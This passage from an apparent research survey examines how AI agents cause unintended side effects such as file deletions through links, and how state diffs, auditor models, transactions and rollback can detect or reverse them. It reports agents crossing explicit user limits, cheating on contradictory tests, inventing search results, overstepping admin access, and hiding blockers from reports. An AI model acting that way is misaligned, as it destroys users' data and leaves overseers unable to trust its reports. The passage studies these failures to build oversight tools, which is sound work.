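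When an agent breaks an instruction, it is hard to tell from the outside whether it disregarded the instruction or broke it by accident. The developer with the junction and the owner of the family photos had both set an explicit limit, and both agents crossed it. In one case, there is a plausible way the agent could have done so unintentionally. No such explanation is on record for the other, which may only mean that nobody published one. SABENCH provides clearer evidence that models sometimes disregard instructions, since all of them had been told to ask when a request was ambiguous, and they often didn't.

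The tests therefore tend to pose a different problem from the incidents. In most of the tests with coding and office agents, the agent names the affected file or message in its own command, so the change is trivial to predict but harder to recognize as unwanted. Links, junctions and shared storage volumes appear in several of the incidents but hardly at all in these tests. A model could score much better on SABENCH or VeriHarm-Bench without becoming more likely to notice a junction.

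### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

The rate of such incidents is unknown, because neither the total number of incidents nor the number of agent sessions is known. If the seven cases described here were the only ones in a million sessions, agents would cause such a loss about once in 143,000 sessions. If there were a billion sessions, it would be about once in 143 million. There is no public data to show which estimate is closer.

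Reported failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Someone has to notice the loss, blame the agent and write about it, and others have to find the story interesting. The loss of a law professor's notes made international news even though the professor got them back. A deleted home folder is more likely to be reported than a wrong number in an old spreadsheet, which can go unnoticed for years. The reports entirely omit side effects that neither the agent nor the user observes, which are the ones most like the original folder example.

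Controlled tests have a known number of attempts, but their designers choose tasks that are likely to cause trouble. The results are therefore useful for comparing models but less suited to estimating how often ordinary work goes wrong. Estimating that rate reliably would require a random sample of everyday sessions, a state diff for each one, and someone to judge which differences the user would have minded. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 internal tasks comes closest to such a sample, although it counted warnings about the agent's behavior rather than changes to the computer.

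## Ways to detect, trace and reverse an agent's unintended effects

A researcher could use state diffs to count unintended effects across many sessions, and a single agent can use them to detect its own. The comparison is best done by the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Other methods are to keep a written record of what the agent believes, have a second model inspect the results, predict a command's effects in advance, or save enough of the old state to undo the damage.

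### Comparing declared effects with a state diff

The method has five steps:

1. The agent declares which facts its next command should change.
2. The harness records the state of the disk.
3. The agent runs the command.
4. The harness records the state again and lists every difference.
5. The harness looks for differences that the agent didn't declare, and for declared changes that didn't happen.

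Suppose the folder "test" holds ten files and the link to "data". Before deleting it, the agent declares 12 changes: the loss of the ten files, the link and the folder itself. The diff contains 65 changes, including all 12 declared ones, so 53 are undeclared. A diff doesn't show what made a change, so the harness also needs the operating system's log of which program touched which file. The log shows that another program made 5 of the undeclared changes while writing its own records. The other 48 are files that the agent's command deleted from "data" because it followed the link.

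The diff revealed this without anyone having to write a law about links. The declaration works like a default. The agent presumes that everything outside the 12 changes stays the same, and each undeclared difference rebuts that presumption for one fact. Under Pollock's rules for temporal projection, seeing the empty folder would have had the same effect, but the agent had no reason to look there, whereas the diff covers "data" regardless.

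If the harness compares states before and after every command, it can also show when a loss happened. An agent that first finds "data" empty at step 60 can't tell from that alone whether the files vanished at step 40 or step 55, but the comparison would show that they vanished during step 40. If a declared change is missing from the diff, something stopped the command from having its normal effect. The diff reveals this even if nobody had thought of that obstacle.

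The declaration resembles a procedure's "modifies" clause, but a verifier checks such a clause for every possible run before the program is used, while a diff checks only a single run, after the files are gone.

*EvoUndo* (2026) applies the method to agents that modify their own harness. The system rejects a modification if it has any effect outside the declared list. In one test, the researchers omitted at least one real effect from each of 300 declarations, and the system caught all 300. It raised no false alarms on 300 complete declarations, or in 300 further runs where only incidental details such as timestamps varied. The false-alarm result is more useful than the detection result. An undeclared effect is easy to find once the recorded state includes it, but users would soon ignore a check that flagged every new timestamp.

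In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tested a coarser kind of declaration. Their harness runs a shell command only if the model names the kind of action and gives a reason of at least 20 characters. The seven kinds include collecting information, making a lasting change and cleaning up temporary files. The harness compares the workspace before and after each command and records a contradiction if, for example, a command declared as read-only changed a file.

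The test used 206 programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, because their tests contradict the instructions. Two open models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. Two people read the models' stated reasons and found the cheating disclosed in 44 of those. For instance, one model wrote that it was inserting a table of expected values to pass the tests. The comparison with the diff produced a contradiction in only 3 runs, and the stated reasons had already disclosed the cheating in all 3.

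These results are better evidence for asking for reasons than for comparing effects. They also concern cheating, which a model can describe, but an agent can't disclose a side effect it hasn't noticed. Seven kinds of act are too few for the folder example, because if the agent declares the deletion as a lasting change, the declaration stays true however many files are lost. The harness would list the losses in its journal but would flag them only if someone had marked "data" as protected. A list of 12 expected changes is more specific, so a diff can more easily show that it's wrong.

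To write such a list, the agent must know what its tools normally do. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) finds this out partly by experiment. It calls each function of some simulated services from up to 40 starting states until 20 calls have succeeded, and counts the function as a write if any successful call changed the state. Of 128 functions, 79 only read and 49 write, and 16 of the writes are unsafe to repeat. People and models disagreed about how to describe some effects, such as whether overwriting a file's contents counts as deletion.

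Experiments like these can substitute for effect axioms that nobody has written, but they tend to miss rare conditions. If one folder in 1,000 contains a link, 20 trial deletions have only about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of including such a folder.

For routine jobs, someone can specify the correct final state in advance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases, such as returns and insurance claims. Its checker accepts any route to the right result but rejects extra effects, such as a duplicate support ticket. For a one-off request, nobody has written out the correct final state, so the harness must rely on the agent's own declaration.

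### Written belief states

An agent also has to carry what it learns from one command to the next. Many agents rely on the growing text of the session, where outdated facts stand next to current ones. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, had the model maintain an explicit description of the current state instead. Their system, PoS (Progression of States), works in a cycle:

1. The model lists the things that matter to the task, the condition of each and the relations between them, and notes where each entry came from and how confident it is.
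2. It lists what it still has to find out and what it still has to do, and chooses one item to work on.
3. It acts, then drafts an updated description.
4. A checker looks for contradictions within the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and between the draft and the evidence. The model revises the draft before adopting it.
5. The system measures whether the agent is making progress, and intervenes if it isn't.

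The measure of progress is, for each type of open item,

health = 1 − P · max(S, R)

P is the share of open items that have stayed open over the last several steps, S is the share of those steps without progress, and R is how often the same state recurred. The system calculates this separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the lower result.

Suppose the agent's program can't find its input at step 60, and the agent starts rewriting code that was working. If its only open item stays open for ten steps, eight of them bring no progress and states rarely repeat, its health is 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If that is below the threshold, the system steps in, and what it requires depends on how the agent worded the item. If the agent wrote "find out why the input is missing", the system requires new evidence, which might lead the agent to list "data". If the agent wrote "make the program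 run", the system requires a change relevant to the task, and the agent might just keep rewriting code.

Luo and colleagues used several tests. ALFWorld consists of simulated household tasks, LOCA-Bench gives agents jobs to carry out in environments with increasingly long descriptions, and RCA-100 asks them to diagnose failures in systems built from many small services. These are the success rates for the model Qwen3.7-Plus:

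| Test | Full history | Best other method | PoS | PoS without the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 73.9% |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% |
| RCA-100 | 24.3% | 28.2% | 38.8% | 31.1% |

PoS also came first on all three tests with two other models. Those models already did well on ALFWorld, and PoS's lead over the best alternative there shrank to about 2 points. On RCA-100, its lead was 9 to 11 points with every model.

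Without the consistency check, the written description helped little on LOCA-Bench. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 1 point higher than with the full history, and the other two models scored slightly lower. This fits Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that an agent's old notes can lead it to move a locked file. However, the checking uses many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On RCA-100, PoS used about five times as many as an agent with the plain history.

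Keeping records outside the prompt can also help an agent finish a long job. In *InfiAgent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to read and summarize 80 papers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet covered all 80 in every run when its progress was stored in files, but only 27.7 on average when it had to rely on a compressed history instead.

These records are less suited to catching side effects. PoS keeps only facts relevant to the task, so the contents of "data" would appear in the description only if the agent expected to need them. The checker compares the description with evidence the agent has already gathered. If the deletion finishes without an error and nobody lists the files in "data", no evidence contradicts the belief that they are still there.

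### Audits by a second model

An agent that judges its own work can record its mistakes as facts. To prevent this, *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps the record of the task but can't see or operate the computer. It writes a small assignment with criteria for success and limits on what may change. An executor, which starts without the earlier conversation, carries out the assignment and reports back. An auditor, which also starts fresh and has read-only access, then inspects the computer directly.

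The auditor can use the executor's report to find the relevant files, but not as proof that the work is done. The manager marks an item complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. After each round, the harness discards the executor's conversation and keeps the audited record.

This arrangement raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's completion rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop programs with the command line. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, the rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. On OSWorld 2.0's desktop tasks, Qwen's rate rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 of 34 tasks instead of 7. The OSWorld comparisons are weaker evidence because the two setups also operated the computer in different ways. The arrangement used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

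In one case, an agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and document the errors before and after. Working alone, it changed the spreadsheet before it had finished documenting the original errors. With the three roles, the manager listed the missing evidence as an open requirement, so the next executor collected it before making the repair. In the folder example, deleting "test" also destroys the link, so the agent likewise has to record the folder's contents first to be able to tell later what happened.

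How well an auditor detects side effects depends on its assignment. If the assignment only requires that "test" be gone, the auditor will correctly confirm that it is. To catch the loss of f, the auditor would need a diff and an assignment that forbids changes outside "test".

Audits also help less when there is little to inspect during the task. Luo and colleagues ran this harness on RCA-100, where an agent has to weigh uncertain explanations. With the model GLM-5.3, the harness scored 31.1%, slightly below the 32.0% for the plain history.

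### Where errors enter a run

A check has to happen before an error spreads. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed multi-agent runs back to the first error that led to the failure. Where they could measure its position, that error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs it was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 25 an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. Only 10 failures began with an observation that an agent misread or dropped.

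In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the failure. Agents acted on it in 7 of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. When agents responded to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan, but no response fully corrected it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

For each run, Wang and colleagues also judged which measures would have detected the error and been able to act on it:

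| Measure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge who reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Saving and restoring earlier states | 1% |

Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, which seems to conflict with the bottom row. The likely explanation is that a saved state helps only after someone has noticed the error and worked out when it began. In another 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

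A language model did all of the study's annotation, and nobody has tested whether the measures would have prevented these failures. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the results are better evidence about false beliefs than about side effects.

In an example that Wang and colleagues take from another test, both the agent's own state and its environment needed correcting. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would have removed its belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

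### Predicting or rehearsing a command

The methods so far find an effect after it has happened. A model that predicts a command's result could warn the agent beforehand. The harness would give the model the current state and the proposed command, then run the command only if the predicted changes stayed within the user's limits. Afterward, developers could compare the prediction with the actual diff and use any errors to improve the model. WorldCoder, a 2024 system that Luo and colleagues cite, models its environment as a program that it writes while interacting with that environment.

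Current language models' predictions aren't accurate enough to rely on alone. In *EnvSimBench*, a test by Liu and colleagues, models often left out secondary effects, where a warning is most needed. A prediction of 12 changes is therefore weak evidence that there will be only 12.

A poor predictor can still be useful if responding to a warning takes little time. Suppose that one deletion in 1,000 would destroy valuable files, and that the predictor catches 60% of these but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless deletions. In 100,000 deletions, it would flag 60 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 18 would be real. If each alarm interrupted the user, the user would soon stop reading them, but the agent could instead respond to each alarm by listing the folder's contents, which would take about a second.

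The harness can also run the command on a copy and check what changes. It then doesn't have to predict how the command treats links, because it runs the real command. But the copy must be completely separate from the original. If the copied "test" still contains a link to the real "data", the trial run will delete the real files. In September's reported loss of 48,218 files, a Windows junction apparently led from a test copy to the original in a similar way.

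Built-in previews aren't always reliable. *ETAS* (2026) cites a user of the coding tool aider who wanted to review a patch before applying it. The option to show the differences changed the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch. An agent that trusted the first option's name would have declared the command read-only even though it wrote to the files.

### Snapshots, transactions and undo

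Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. They proposed letting an agent act first and having a person review the outcome, as long as that person can undo it or the possible damage is limited. Their system might keep a copy of an email before deleting it. It can also group several actions and reverse them all if one fails. Where undo isn't possible, the user can limit the agent's permissions, for instance by letting it read email but not send any.

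Newer systems hold changes back until someone or something has checked them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, borrowed the idea of a transaction from databases:

1. The harness opens a transaction for the whole task.
2. It puts changes to files in a private view. The agent can see them there, but other users can't.
3. It places messages and other outside actions in an outbox without sending them.
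4. It checks all the changes and messages together, including which earlier results they drew on.
5. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards everything.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Its designers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon covers, so the result doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar kinds of risk.

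In one workflow that closely resembles the folder example, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions. In the folder example, when the agent deletes "test", the private view would show 12 + 48 = 60 deletions, and a limit of 50 would stop them. The same limit would not catch a link to a folder with three valuable files. Comparing the private view with the 12 changes the agent declared would catch both cases before any files were lost.

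Many agent programs also let the user rewind the conversation to an earlier point. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns does not undo file changes or recall messages already sent. If the user rewinds from step 60 to step 30 and leaves the disk alone, the agent will act as if "test" still exists and "data" is full. The reverse mistake is to restore the disk but keep notes from the abandoned steps. A complete rollback has to return the disk, the conversation and the agent's stored notes to the same point.

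Rollback mechanisms are still rare in research on agents that keep running and retain memory between tasks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%.

### Effects that slip past these methods

The folder "data" is elsewhere on the disk. If the harness records only the workspace that contains "test", the diff will show 12 changes, all of them declared, and the deletion will appear to have had no unintended effects. Recording only the workspace assumes that nothing outside it will change. To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out folders such as ".git", which holds a project's version history. *EvoUndo*'s results likewise don't extend to outside programs or the network.

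Bobadilla and colleagues closed this gap by confining commands to the recorded workspace and cutting off the network, so the agent couldn't cause lasting effects elsewhere. This is the most reliable solution, but an agent that has to update a live service can't use it.

Even within the recorded area, a harness can miss part of the state. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, the command "cd", which switches the current folder, changes only hidden state that the underlying benchmark's checker never compares. On a real computer, the next command to delete "test" might then apply to a different folder with that name.

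Messages and payments are harder to reverse than changes to files. Cordon can hold a message in its outbox, but after sending it, Cordon can only record that it was sent and help with repairs. Some messages can't be held because the agent needs a reply before it can continue its task.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can repeat a payment. In an example from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes, and the harness returns it to a point before the transfer. The bank uses reference numbers to recognize repeated requests, but the agent generates a new number when it retries the transfer, so the bank treats the request as a second payment and Bob receives $1,000. In tests with a simulated bank, all 10 restores led to a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

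A persistence rule would be correct here, since the money stays sent whatever happens to the agent's memory. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the state that the harness restores. If the agent then asks for the same transfer, the harness returns the bank's earlier reply instead of paying again. The system, which they had not yet built, would rely on a language model to decide whether two requests mean the same thing.

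Some effects appear only after the diff is taken. Suppose an agent shortens the time for which a backup service keeps old copies. The diff shows one changed setting, as the agent declared. That night the service deletes a year of backups. A second diff the next morning would include this loss, but also everything else that had changed by then. If other programs make 5 changes during each command, 200 commands would add 1,000 unrelated entries to that diff. Patil and colleagues warn that other work may build on the faulty state in the meantime, which makes that state harder to undo.

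Changes the agent didn't make complicate both tracing and undo. Restoring the whole disk to its state before step 40 would recover the 48 files, but it would also bring back "test" and erase the other program's 5 changes. Zheng and colleagues list a report from Cursor users that undoing one agent's work also reverted unrelated agents' work. Restoring only the 48 files avoids these problems, unless someone has since saved new files under the same names.

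The agent may also have indirectly caused a change made by another program. If a script cancels a customer's order because the agent deleted a file from "data", the log will list only the script as the source of the cancellation. Some of the 5 changes that looked unrelated could be indirect effects of the deletion. To find out, someone would have to learn why the other program acted, which neither the diff nor the log records.

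A diff can also be too long to read. If a software update changes 10,000 files and a reviewer spends two seconds on each, the review takes more than five hours. Grouping the entries helps when the damage is concentrated, since the 48 losses become a single line about "data". But one overwritten settings file can go unnoticed in a group of routine changes. To sort the entries by importance, a reviewer or a model has to judge which are relevant, much as Dennett's last robot did. Length is a problem for models too. Wang and colleagues left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because they thought neither a person nor a model would read them in one pass.

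Finally, the user may learn about a run only from the agent's report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behavior "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

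A missing file may be the first visible sign of an earlier side effect. Suppose the agent finds at step 60 that its input is gone, substitutes sample data so the program will run, and reports success. The user then has no reason to look at "data" before the backup at step 90 overwrites the last good copy. Asking the agent for its reasons helps only as far as it answers candidly, and all of the cheating that Bobadilla and colleagues caught came to light through such answers. A harness can avoid relying on the agent's candor by attaching its own diff to the agent's report, so the user sees that 48 files are missing from "data" whatever the agent wrote.
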